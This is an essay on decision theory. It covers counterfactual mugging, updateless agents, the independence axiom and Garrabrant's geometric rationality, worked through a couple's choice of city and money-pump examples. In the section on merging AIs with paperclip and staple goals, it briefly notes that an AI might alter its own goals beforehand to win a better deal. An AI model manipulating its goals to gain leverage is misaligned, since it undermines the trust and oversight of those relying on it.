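Suppose Omega can make mistakes and predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. In the mugging, paying is then worth ½(10,000q − 100) dollars and refusing is worth ½ × 10,000(1 − q). Paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%, so Omega needs to be only slightly better than chance. Soares and Fallenstein likewise note that these problems arise with imperfect predictors, such as programmers who can predict their own program 90% of the time. In Leong's dilemma, paying also remains better on average if Omega is even slightly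 better than chance. But paying is no longer guaranteed to be better in every case, because an unlucky payer loses $1,000,001 and a lucky refuser loses nothing. Leong's dilemma therefore depends on a perfect predictor more than the mugging does, since that guarantee is what makes it distinctive.

Paying may also reward extortion. In the original counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Leong and another LessWrong user discovered independently, Omega asks for $100 whichever way a coin lands and gives $10,000 to an agent that would also have paid had it landed the other way, so an agent that pays either way gains $9,900. One commenter points out that the refined version replaces this bribe with a threat. An agent known to respond to bribes benefits by attracting more of them, but an agent known to give in to threats will attract more threats. Leong responds by stipulating that nobody will ever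 find out, that the agent can't deter Omega and that Omega will never do this again.

Judging whole policies often favours refusing extortion. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost an agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher predicts the agent perfectly and will release the virus only if the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that updates will pay. But an agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the demand. Omega, by contrast, asks for the dollar whatever it predicts, so refusing to pay doesn't prevent the demand.

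### From which earlier standpoint?

An updateless agent must rank its policies from some earlier standpoint, and it isn't always clear which one. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises an early form of this problem by asking where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. When Omega asks for the money, the agent knows the coin landed tails, so the 0.5s can only be probabilities it used to have, or would have had if someone had asked.

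Whether an agent pays can depend on when it ranks its policies. Suppose the agent is about to open a box. With probability ½, Omega comes out and runs the mugging. Otherwise a rival comes out and gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. Before the agent opens the box, paying Omega is worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475 and refusing is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, so an agent that sticks to this ranking will refuse. Once Omega has come out, but before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so an agent that sticks to this later ranking will pay. Both rankings ignore how the coin landed. They would agree only if the rival's chance of appearing were below about a third.

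Soto thinks this dependence on earlier beliefs is a serious problem when updateless agents interact. Agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that conflict, and an agent that started with bad beliefs may keep following the policy it chose because of them. Yudkowsky replies that updatelessness doesn't mean refusing to learn, and Soto agrees. But the agent's earlier self must still decide which information later choices should depend on, and Soto argues that no rule for deciding this is independent of what the earlier self believed.

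The earlier self may also never have thought of the situation. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

One commenter on Soto's post thinks agents should update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay if Omega tossed a coin, but would refuse if Omega used a digit of π that the agent had already worked out. Soto doubts that we can draw a sharp line between the two kinds of information. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* raises a similar question about selfish values, and doesn't know whether an agent should freeze them as they are now or rewind them to an earlier state.

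The stability argument picks out a standpoint, since an agent that rewrites itself uses the beliefs it has at that moment. But Nesov's agent had already seen the coin when it heard about the game, so that standpoint comes too late. The problem is less pressing for the money pumps against independence. In Gustafsson's versions, the agent knows the odds and every offer before the toss, so it has an obvious plan to stick to.

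### Does paying violate independence?

One commenter on Garrabrant's argument claims that paying violates independence. Let P be paying $50, N be not paying, and M be a prize of $1 million if the agent would have paid and nothing otherwise. N is better than P on its own, but the agent prefers ½P + ½M to ½N + ½M. Mixing both options with the same lottery seems to reverse the agent's preference.

But M isn't the same lottery in both mixtures, and the commenter notes that its value depends on the choice between P and N. If we write out what the agent actually gets, the policies are:

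Pay: ½(−$50) + ½($1,000,000)

Refuse: ½($0) + ½($0)

Independence concerns mixtures that share a lottery, and these two don't. An expected utility maximiser that chooses between policies will also pay if gaining $1 million would add more utility than losing $50 would remove. Its preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so paying can't violate any of them.

Paying Omega violates separability, because on tails the agent hands over $100 that it would have kept if there had never been a coin. If paying is rational, then separability isn't a general requirement of rationality, and the derivation of independence from separability and dynamic consistency loses a premise. Independence could still be a requirement for some other reason.

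A defender of the derivation could also try to repair it by assuming only a restricted form of separability, under which an agent ignores a branch that didn't happen if its choice makes no difference to what it gets there. The derivation needs nothing stronger, because it uses only trees in which the agent gets C on the other branch whatever it would choose on this one. The mugging isn't a counterexample to the restricted form, because what the agent gets on heads depends on whether it would pay.

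Garrabrant grants that cases like the mugging don't bear directly on Yudkowsky's coin. But he argues that the argument about the coin relies on a step people reject elsewhere, so we should be open to agents that reject it in the coin case too. The usual reason for separability is that heads is no longer possible, but if the agent should pay Omega, that isn't a good enough reason to ignore heads. The restricted version needs a different reason, such as that the agent's choice can't change what happens on the other branch. To challenge that reason, we need an agent that cares about how its branches combine even when its choice on one has no effect on the other.

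## The couple choosing a city: an updateless agent that violates independence

In 2022 Garrabrant described a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob may get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They put the chance of an offer at 80%, and agree to move to California if it comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. This seems fair, because Bob does very well in the more likely case and Alice gets her way in the other.

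The couple, treated as a single agent, prefers Boston to Atlanta. Yet it prefers a policy that gives an 80% chance of California and otherwise Atlanta over one that gives the same chance of California and otherwise Boston. Independence forbids this reversal because both policies include the same chance of California. Unlike counterfactual mugging, this example has no predictor, and the couple's choice of fallback doesn't affect what happens if the offer comes.

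### Multiplying expected utilities

Garrabrant calls this way of choosing *geometric rationality*. The ordinary average of two numbers is half their sum, while their *geometric average* is the square root of their product. A geometrically rational agent has one or more utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and a weight for each function. To judge a lottery L, it works out the expected utility under each function and then takes the weighted geometric average of the results:

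G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … , where the weights add up to 1

If one function has all the weight, this is ordinary expected utility, so geometric rationality is a weaker requirement. Garrabrant offers the definition only as a working model.

He gives no numbers for the couple, but we can make some up. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, we can skip the square root and compare products.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
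|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.3024 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.276 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta in a direct choice but prefers Atlanta as a fallback, because the product of their utilities depends on proportional changes. With no job in prospect, choosing Atlanta over Boston doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's to a third, so the product falls. With California likely, choosing Atlanta as the fallback raises Alice's expected utility by 20% and lowers Bob's by less than 9%, so the product rises.

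The couple violates independence because it takes each person's expected utility across the branches before multiplying the two results. Suppose it instead multiplied the two people's utilities for each city first, making Atlanta worth 0.12, Boston 0.18 and California 0.3, and then took expectations. The couple would then be an expected utility maximiser, and Boston would be the better fallback by 0.276 to 0.264.

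It also prefers some lotteries to any of their prizes. A 25% chance of Atlanta and a 75% chance of Boston gives Alice 0.375 and Bob 0.5, for a product of 0.1875, which is higher than the product from getting either city with certainty. An expected utility maximiser can't have this preference, since an average is never higher than the highest number in it.

This preference violates independence even without California. Boston for certain is the same as a 25% chance of Boston mixed with a 75% chance of Boston. The couple prefers to replace the 25% chance of Boston with a 25% chance of Atlanta, so by independence it should prefer Atlanta to Boston. But it also prefers this lottery to Atlanta for certain, so by the same reasoning it should prefer Boston to Atlanta. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives a similar contradiction for any group whose preferences match a bargaining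 rule that treats members symmetrically and never passes over an option that is better for everyone.

One such rule, John Nash's, maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. The couple's rule is the same if we set each person's utility for no agreement at 0. The couple's choices can depend on where we put that zero. If we add 0.4 to all of Alice's utilities, an expected utility maximiser with her preferences would choose as before, but the couple would score the Atlanta fallback at 0.6384 and the Boston fallback at 0.644, so the reversal would disappear. The couple therefore needs a baseline for each person from which to measure gains, which expected utility theory doesn't supply.

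### Paying a penny for Boston

Suppose the couple's fallback is Boston and someone offers to change it to Atlanta for a penny. The couple accepts. The job offer then fails to arrive, and the same person offers to change Atlanta back to Boston for another penny.

If the couple updates, it drops the California branch, compares 0.18 with 0.12 and pays again. It is then going to Boston, as it was at the start, but has lost two pennies. If it doesn't update, it still compares 0.3024 with 0.276, so it refuses to pay again and moves to Atlanta, having paid one penny for a fallback it wanted. Garrabrant answers the money pump by saying that this couple is happy to move to Atlanta.

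One commenter found this confusing, because the couple seems to prefer Boston to Atlanta but refuses to swap Atlanta for Boston. But the preference for Boston is only about what the couple would choose if California had never been possible.

Economists have proposed the same solution. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) argue that caring about fair procedures as well as fair outcomes can make a person's choices dynamically inconsistent, and that resolute choice can restore consistency.

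Garrabrant applies the idea to plans that nobody made. Suppose the couple accepts the job without discussing a fallback, and the employer withdraws the offer overnight. Alice and Bob may reason that they would have chosen Atlanta if they had thought about it earlier, and move there.

Their answer depends on how far back they go. If p is the chance of an offer, the two policies score:

Atlanta fallback: (0.6 − 0.3p)(0.2 + 0.8p)

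Boston fallback: 0.3(0.6 + 0.4p)

The scores are equal when p is 25% and when it is 100%, where the fallback no longer matters. Below 25% the couple prefers Boston, and between 25% and 100% it prefers Atlanta. Suppose Bob had a 10% chance of the job when he applied and an 80% chance after the interview. The couple should go to Boston if it judges from the day he applied, but to Atlanta if it judges from the day after the interview. As with Omega and its rival, refusing to update doesn't settle which earlier standpoint to use.

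### Writing the offer into the outcome

A commenter on Garrabrant's example argued that the couple doesn't need to violate independence. Its utilities can depend on whether Bob got the offer, so that Atlanta with the offer and Atlanta without it count as different outcomes. The commenter finds this more natural because agents then care about events in the world, whereas in Garrabrant's version what the couple wants seems to depend on its own probabilities.

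The numbers show why this doesn't work. Let u(Atlanta, no offer) and u(Boston, no offer) be any utilities we like. Both policies lead to California if the offer comes, so the difference in their expected utilities is:

(1 − p) × [u(Atlanta, no offer) − u(Boston, no offer)]

For any p below 100%, the sign of this difference depends only on the two utilities, so a couple with these utilities would choose the same fallback whether the chance of an offer was 10% or 80%. Alice and Bob switch fallbacks at 25%, so no utilities that depend only on the city and the offer can reproduce their choices. Including in each outcome the fact that an offer was once possible wouldn't help, since an offer is possible at both 10% and 80%.

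We could go further and include the chance in the outcome. Moving to Atlanta after an 80% chance of California would be a different outcome from moving there after a 10% chance, and we could assign utilities that fit everything the couple does. Caring about that difference isn't absurd. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson argue that chances are objective features of a situation and that people may reasonably value them for their own sake. For many goods, they argue, a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. They leave open whether to describe such values by giving up an axiom or by including chances in the outcomes.

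But the same method can make any preferences coherent. John Broome raised this problem in the 1990s, and Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains it with examples about transitivity. Broome's Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. If we split staying at home into a cowardly version and an ordinary one, his preferences no longer form a cycle. Now suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for no good reason. Splitting A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" removes this cycle too, so if we may always split outcomes this way, transitivity rules out no preferences.

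*On The Independence Axiom* makes the same complaint about independence. No behaviour could violate the axiom if outcomes can include feelings, history and how chance decided matters. Restricting outcomes to things such as money or years of life gives the axiom content, but people then violate it. In the comments, Elliott Thornley defends the broader description of outcomes for Allais's gambles, where the loser may feel extra disappointment. That is fair because people really do experience disappointment, but it would be much less convincing to invent a new outcome whenever someone's choices seemed to violate the axiom.

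Broome's solution is to allow a distinction between two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home because cowardice makes one of them worse. Filipović objects that we often can't apply this test without already knowing which preferences are rational. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly for having refused to visit any. To decide whether the feeling justifies a distinction, we must first decide whether it is rational for him to care about it. Filipović concludes that we should stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity don't hold in every domain.

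Applying Broome's test to the couple raises the original dispute again. Someone who thinks fairness across branches matters will say it is rational to care about Bob's earlier chance of California, and someone who thinks the lost branch is irrelevant will disagree.

Redescribing the outcomes to save independence also weakens the argument for the axiom from separability and dynamic consistency. That argument requires trees in which an agent can meet any outcome in any setting. If outcomes include the chances that came before them, many of these trees are impossible. For example, nobody can move to Atlanta after an 80% chance of California in a tree that doesn't contain California. The argument therefore no longer establishes the axiom for all lotteries. Under either description, the couple still goes to Atlanta and refuses to pay for Boston.

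### Why not add the utilities?

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if a group and all its members have preferences that satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The weights are positive if the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer.

Suppose Alice's utility has weight w and Bob's has weight 1 − w. Choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 0.3 and lowers Bob's by 0.4, so the couple should choose Atlanta if w is above 4/7 and Boston if it is below. The same comparison determines the fallback, whatever the chance of California. A couple that adds utilities with fixed weights therefore never reverses its preference.

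One commenter concluded from the theorem that only a weighted sum deserves to be called a group's preferences, and that other rules are just mechanisms for reaching decisions. This is circular as an argument against Garrabrant, because the theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence. The couple meets Harsanyi's other condition, because if a lottery gives both Alice and Bob higher expected utility, the product of their expected utilities is higher too. The theorem does establish that this kind of fairness requires giving up one of the axioms, since a group that respects its members' shared preferences and doesn't use a weighted sum can't satisfy them all.

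The economist Peter Diamond thought that fairness justified violating independence. In the version of his example that Bradley and Stefánsson discuss, an official can give an indivisible good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie or toss a coin to decide. Robbie and Bobbie are equally deserving and would benefit equally. All three options are equally good according to Harsanyi's theory, but many people prefer the coin because it gives both of them a chance.

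Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends the axioms against this intuition by suggesting other reasons why the coin appeals to us. People may feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over, in which case the toss changes the outcome. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. An arbitrator who satisfies the axioms can value all of this. To set these reasons aside, Peitler asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator tossing the coin in secret, and doubts that we would still give up the axioms for such a toss.

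Alice and Bob's rule would still favour the secret coin, because it depends on their expected utilities and not on whether the toss is public. Whether that counts against the rule depends on whether a chance is worth having if you never know you had it. I doubt intuition alone can settle this, since most of the fair lotteries we have experienced were public.

The couple's preference still reverses under Peitler's alternative, which measures each person's utility on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the best option available to them, and adds the results. With only Atlanta and Boston available, and no agreement at 0, Atlanta scores 0.6/0.6 + 0.2/0.6 ≈ 1.33 and Boston scores 0.3/0.6 + 0.6/0.6 = 1.5. With the 80% chance of California, the best policy for Alice is to live in Atlanta whatever happens, which gives her 0.6, and the best policy for Bob gives him 0.92. The Atlanta fallback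 then scores 0.36/0.6 + 0.84/0.92 ≈ 1.51, slightly more than the Boston fallback's 0.3/0.6 + 0.92/0.92 = 1.5.

This is possible because Peitler requires the choice in each bargaining problem to fit some preferences that satisfy the axioms, but those preferences can differ between problems. The possibility of California changes the scale on which Bob's utility counts. So a group with no preference for tossing coins can still let a branch that didn't happen affect where it lives, provided it keeps the scale it started with.

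The couple's own rule can also look like expected utility on any single problem. At the start, with an 80% chance of California, the couple chooses the policy that gives Alice 0.36 and Bob 0.84. That policy also maximises a weighted sum in which Alice has weight 0.7 and Bob 0.3. If the couple adopted those weights permanently, it would go to Atlanta when no offer came, even if it updated, and nobody could money-pump it. A commenter on a later post about merging agents says more generally that a merger that can't be improved for everyone will maximise some weighted sum, with a coin toss needed only where several options tie.

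This weakens the example as a case against expected utility. The reversal shows up when we compare what the couple would do in different problems, such as one with a 10% chance of an offer and one with an 80% chance. If the couple will only ever face one of these problems, and can fix its weights at the start, we can't tell from its behavior that it violates independence.

### Compensation, and whether couples have preferences

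Another objection is that the couple has overlooked a better deal, in which Bob insures Alice against having to live in Boston. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 0.3 and Bob 0.92. If Bob gives Alice 0.07 on average, she expects 0.37 and he 0.85, and both do better than with Atlanta as the fallback. Garrabrant agrees that people who can make such transfers freely should maximise the total and then compensate each other. He chose a decision about where to spend a lifetime because it is hard to compensate someone for that. The example therefore applies only where compensation is impossible or wasteful.

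The same critic argued that the agreement merely changes Bob's options. If no offer comes, Bob still wants to live in Boston, but going there would now mean breaking a promise and upsetting Alice. On this view, the couple is two people with ordinary preferences and a contract, not a third agent with strange preferences of its own.

Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks individual people also have different kinds of preferences, and that it makes sense for them to balance these in the same way. For example, a person who wants both adventure and security might choose security in one branch because they get so much adventure in another.

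The comparison is imperfect. Alice has a claim to fair treatment because she is a person who would have to live with the result, but it isn't obvious that a person owes the same fairness to their own wish for security. The case for geometric rationality is strongest for groups, and a defender of expected utility can accept it for groups and reject it for individuals.

### When both people expect to lose

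Even as a rule for groups, it faces an objection from moral philosophy. *Prioritarianism* is the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. In its *ex ante* form, we estimate how well off each person can expect to be, give extra weight to gains for those with lower expectations, and add up the results. The couple's rule has this form if we treat utility as a measure of well-being, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a logarithm rises more slowly as the number gets larger.

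In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2022) shows that this kind of rule can lead a group through a series of choices that lowers everyone's expected well-being. In his example, adapted to Alice and Bob, the couple chooses between an even option and an uneven one after a fair coin toss.

| | After heads | After tails | Expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
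| Even option | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Uneven option | Alice 0.8, Bob 0.3 | Alice 0.3, Bob 0.8 | 0.55 each |

After heads, the even option has a product of 0.25 and the uneven one has a product of 0.24, so an updating couple chooses the even option. It does the same after tails. Before the toss, Alice and Bob therefore each expect 0.5, but each would expect 0.55 if the couple planned to take the uneven option whichever way the coin landed.

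Multiplying before averaging would be no better. That rule satisfies independence, but it already prefers the even option before the toss, by 0.25 to 0.24, when both people would expect to gain from the uneven one.

An updateless couple avoids the problem. It compares whole plans before the toss, gives the uneven plan a value of 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and sticks to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this solution for two reasons. One is that he thinks the choice of standpoint is arbitrary. If everyone judges plans from the first choice they ever face, the problem returns when Alice makes the decision after heads and Bob makes it after tails. If everyone judges plans from the beginning of time, we need to know how well off people could expect to be before it was settled that they would exist, and it is doubtful that there is an answer.

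His other reason concerns the motive for the rule. After heads, the updateless couple knowingly gives Alice 0.8 and Bob 0.3 when both could have had 0.5. Someone who cares about the worse off should want to help Bob now, since Bob's earlier chance of doing well no longer helps him. Similarly, in Garrabrant's example, if no offer comes, Bob doesn't get to live in California, and he gets 0.2 in Atlanta when he could have had 0.6 in Boston.

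The couple can answer that they both wanted this plan when they made it. That is a good answer if Bob complains, because he accepted a risk in return for a better prospect. It is a weaker answer if the couple never made a plan and reconstructs one afterwards, because Bob then loses out under an agreement he didn't make.

### Paperclips and staples

The couple's problem also arises when two agents consider merging into one. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs in this position. One wants paperclips and gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants staples on the same terms. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

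Suppose the two AIs build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities. It will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If both AIs know in advance which goal that is, the AI with the other goal will refuse to merge. Dai thinks each would agree only if it had close to a 50% chance of getting what it wants. The successor must therefore prefer a 50/50 gamble between the two goals to getting either one for certain, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

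The couple's rule gives the required result. Suppose the successor pursues paperclips with probability q and staples otherwise, and would succeed at either goal. The product is then q(1 − q), which is highest when q is ½. Making staples slightly harder to produce would scale down the product but leave the best value of q unchanged.

A commenter suggested that the AIs could let a trusted coin toss decide which of them gets their combined resources, then build an ordinary expected utility maximiser for the winner. This works, but the violation of independence then occurs before the toss, when the AIs as a group prefer tossing the coin to either result. It also works only if nobody revisits the decision after the toss. A merged agent that kept the product rule and updated would want to toss again as soon as the coin had landed, like the mother in Mark Machina's example who has one treat and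 two children.

Another commenter asked why the chance should be close to 50%, since an AI that would probably win a war could hold out for more. Unequal weights in the geometric average would allow for this. The argument holds as long as both AIs demand a substantial chance.

In Dai's second example, two AIs with the same values but different beliefs find a safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ because the AIs started with different probabilities. Each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than the dollar is worth to it. A merged agent that averaged their probabilities would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and so try neither. Knowing this, the two AIs would refuse to merge. So even agents that want the same thing may be unwilling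 to become a single expected utility maximiser. Dai concludes that standard decision theory suits individuals, and that agents that represent groups may need a broader idea of rationality.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took up this line of thought in 2025 as part of a theory of agents made up of smaller agents. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities must give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob or be indifferent about who gets it. Ngo first argued that they might want the successor to value fairness, and that maximising a weighted sum rules this out. He cited Garrabrant's rejection of independence as resting on similar reasoning.

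A commenter replied that Ngo hadn't taken the utilities seriously. If Alice's utility is proportional to cake, she will accept slightly more than twice as much cake in half of all cases and none in the rest. The successor could give everything to whichever of them was easier to supply, and both would expect to gain. Ngo agreed and rewrote the passage. He now argues that an indifferent successor is fragile, because the smallest incentive could make it favour one side, and that whoever loses a coin toss has a strong reason to go back on the deal. He also argues that people can't foresee every situation when they merge, so they want an arrangement that keeps protecting each of them separately.

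In the discussion that followed, someone proposed that two AIs could watch each other build the successor, check its code and then shut themselves down, leaving no loser to break the agreement. Ngo answered that this works only if the AI's goals are explicit in the code, and that an AI might change its own goals beforehand to get a better deal. These are serious obstacles to a merger, but they concern trust and foresight. Because of them, real agents might avoid handing everything to an expected utility maximiser even if rationality required agents that could trust each other completely to satisfy independence.

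## An agent that decides only once: what coherence could mean for it

Alice and Bob rank whole plans, stick to the one they rank highest and can't be money-pumped, so the usual argument for independence doesn't apply to them. In December 2022, Garrabrant and Nesov discussed whether anything else limits how an updateless agent may rank its plans. They agreed on more than their conclusions suggest.

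### The exchange

A LessWrong user asked whether expected utility maximisers are a good model of dangerous AI systems. Garrabrant answered that the concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that after an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which it would have observed something else. He thought the discovery of updatelessness should have made people reconsider utility theory, and that they had failed to notice. He later added that he meant only that rational agents don't have to have utility functions, not that they can't.

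Another user, Eric Chen, asked whether updateless agents with suitably coherent preferences would still have utility functions. Garrabrant replied that they would if "suitably coherent" includes independence, but he saw no good argument that they should satisfy independence. Chen then asked what justifies stating updateless decision theory in terms of expected utility, since every major theorem that derives expected utility needs some form of separability.

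Garrabrant answered that the theory can do without it. An updateless agent can have any complete ranking of lotteries, even one that violates independence. Each policy results in a lottery, and the agent takes the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. He added that he didn't think anyone really understands decision theory. He was confident only that anyone convinced by the usual style of argument for independence should also be convinced by arguments for updating, and so end up with an agent that isn't reflectively stable.

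Nesov raised a different problem, which is that we can ask whether decisions are coherent only if there are several situations in which the agent could decide. An agent that picks a policy makes one decision in one situation. We can describe its options as lotteries, but it still picks one lottery from one list, whereas coherence concerns what it would pick from various shorter lists. To ask about those, we have to imagine that someone prohibits most of the policies after the agent has settled its preferences but just before it decides, and that the agent then updates on which policies are left. An updateless agent doesn't go through this process.

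Garrabrant wasn't sure that they disagreed. He accepted that updateless decision theory doesn't really equip us to talk about coherence, and said this makes it weird to state the theory in terms of expected utility. But this didn't convince him that rational agents should end up with utilities.

Nesov concluded instead that both sides were missing something. He thinks every decision theory should include some principle of coherence, which he could only describe as "of unclear kind", and that this principle points to something other than pure updatelessness. Under expected utility theory, agents update when they shouldn't, while updatelessness lacks a concept of coherence. In these incomplete forms, neither can be used to refute the other, so expected utility is "no more a mistake than updatelessness".

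After reading this, Chen restated the problem in terms of probabilities. An updateless agent's starting beliefs permanently fix how likely each possible world is, so choosing a policy means choosing the prizes of a single lottery whose probabilities are already set. Independence also compares lotteries with different probabilities, such as one where C is 80% likely and one where C is impossible. To apply it, we have to ask what the agent would have chosen if it had started with other beliefs, and Chen couldn't see why rationality should require those choices to be consistent with each other.

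A later LessWrong comment suggests where coherence might belong by distinguishing two ways a set of actions can be unified. A single decision can direct all of them, as when an updateless agent chooses its policy. Some of those actions, such as handing $100 to Omega, will look contrary to what the agent wants when considered individually. Alternatively, the actions can come from separate decisions, each made after its own observation, that express the same preferences. We might not want to attribute all of these decisions to a single agent, but we can still introduce a larger entity that includes them and has consistent preferences, although no single decision optimises everything it does.

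A charity with offices in several countries is a rough analogy. If each office responds to local news and nobody approves an overall plan, the charity has many decision-makers. We can still ask whether their decisions fit together, since they are supposed to serve the same aims. Coherence can then apply to the decisions taken together, but this doesn't tell us what fitting together requires, and the comment leaves open whether it requires maximizing expected utility.

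### The argument in steps

We can set out the reasoning that starts from Nesov's point as follows:

1. Coherence is a relation between decisions that an agent makes in different situations.
2. An updateless agent makes one decision in one situation.
3. So its decision has nothing to be coherent with.
4. The only reason to require expected utility is that an agent's decisions must be coherent.
5. So nothing requires an updateless agent to maximise expected utility.

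Nesov accepts something like this as a description of pure updatelessness, but he takes it as a reason to look for a better theory. Garrabrant is content with the conclusion.

The best-known defence of expected utility fits step 4. As *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* presents it, violating the axioms disposes an agent to make sequences of choices that guarantee it a loss. An agent that chooses only once never makes such a sequence. But step 4 also rules out every other kind of defence, and one of them doesn't depend on sequences.

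In *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), Benja Fallenstein was impressed but not fully convinced by Yudkowsky's money pump, and asked whether an agent could violate independence only when nobody could exploit it. Fallenstein's answer is that the axioms describe what it takes to be trying to steer the future in a consistent direction. An agent could lack such a direction even if nobody ever took money from it.

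### What one choice reveals

In the coin tree, the agent has two possible acts on heads and two on tails, so it picks one of four policies. Six strict rankings put that policy first, and we can't tell from this one choice which of them the agent has.

The choice is also compatible with expected utility. We can give a utility of 1 to every outcome the chosen policy might lead to and 0 to everything else, so that no policy can score higher. As with the couple, a single choice from a single list can't show that an agent violates independence. We need to know what the agent would choose from other lists.

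Suppose the agent really might face different lists. Which one it gets is then another thing it can observe, and its policy can cover each case. Imagine that Alice and Bob don't yet know how good Bob's chances are. They think it equally likely that he will turn out to have a 20% chance of the job or an 80% chance. If a 20% chance were the only possibility, they would choose Boston as the fallback, by 0.204 to 0.1944. If an 80% chance were the only possibility, they would choose Atlanta. But an updateless couple chooses for both cases at once:

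| Fallback if the chance is 20% | Fallback if the chance is 80% | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | Atlanta | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.2700 |
| Atlanta | Boston | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.2688 |
| Boston | Atlanta | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.2508 |
| Boston | Boston | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.2400 |

They choose Atlanta either way, because Bob's overall chance is 50% and they prefer Atlanta whenever his chance is above 25%. The reversal disappears because the two decisions that seemed to conflict are now parts of one decision. This supports Nesov's description. An agent that looks far enough back includes in its first decision any second situation it might actually be in. The only lists left over are ones that the agent gives no chance of facing.

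Fallenstein asks why anyone should care about coherence when an agent decides only once. If the choice is about something like how to save the world, nobody will face a series of similar choices that we could check for consistency. A perfect reasoner could work out what to do in every conceivable situation and write it in a lookup table, so it would face a single choice between tables. People can't do this, and they don't know exactly which options they will have, so they need general principles that would work for any set of options.

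Fallenstein turns this into a story about a genie, an extremely capable AI that can comprehend all the lookup tables available to it. A person has to write a formula that specifies which table is best, without being able to survey the tables. The formula therefore has to give sensible answers for many possible sets of tables, even though the genie will apply it to only one.

Fallenstein's first requirement is that the formula rank all the options and pick the highest-ranked one available. If the genie would choose A from A and B, it can't choose B when C is added. In one of Fallenstein's examples, a manager seems to break this rule. She plans to give an employee the same bonus as last year, until she learns she could recommend him for a project he would love. She needs him on her team, so she doesn't recommend him, and then feels she should give him a larger bonus. Fallenstein allows this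 preference, but the manager must express it as a preference about the world. For example, she might want the company to pay people more when it could have given them a better job and decided not to.

Alice and Bob meet the ranking requirement because their rule gives each lottery a score that doesn't depend on what else is available, so adding an option never changes the order of the others. A rule that rescales each person's utility to fit the available options can violate this requirement. So a coherence principle weaker than expected utility can apply even to an agent that decides only once, because it applies to the agent's ranking of policies and doesn't require us to imagine a second decision.

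The story also suggests that step 2 describes an ideal that no real agent meets. A realistic updateless agent can't write down its whole policy at the start, so it has to work out parts of the policy as situations arise. It then makes many decisions, and they should fit together in the sense that each is the entry the complete table would have contained. But this doesn't require independence, because the complete table could be the one that maximises Alice and Bob's product.

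### Conflict within one policy

Step 1 overlooks a kind of coherence that needs only one decision. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and offer Alice and Bob a trade on each side. On heads, they can raise Alice's utility by 0.1 at a cost of 0.3 to Bob. On tails, they can raise Bob's by 0.2 at a cost of 0.2 to Alice. Before the toss, the four policies change their expected utilities by these amounts:

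| Policy | Alice | Bob | When a weighted sum favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 | Alice's weight is between 1 and 3 times Bob's |
| Accept only on heads | +0.05 | −0.15 | Alice's weight is more than 3 times Bob's |
| Accept only on tails | −0.10 | +0.10 | Alice's weight is less than Bob's |
| Accept both trades | −0.05 | −0.05 | Never |

Accepting the heads trade makes sense if Alice matters more than three times as much as Bob, and accepting the tails trade makes sense if Bob matters more than Alice. A policy that accepts both trades weighs the two people inconsistently. Both lose, even though the couple has made only one decision and nobody has exploited them.

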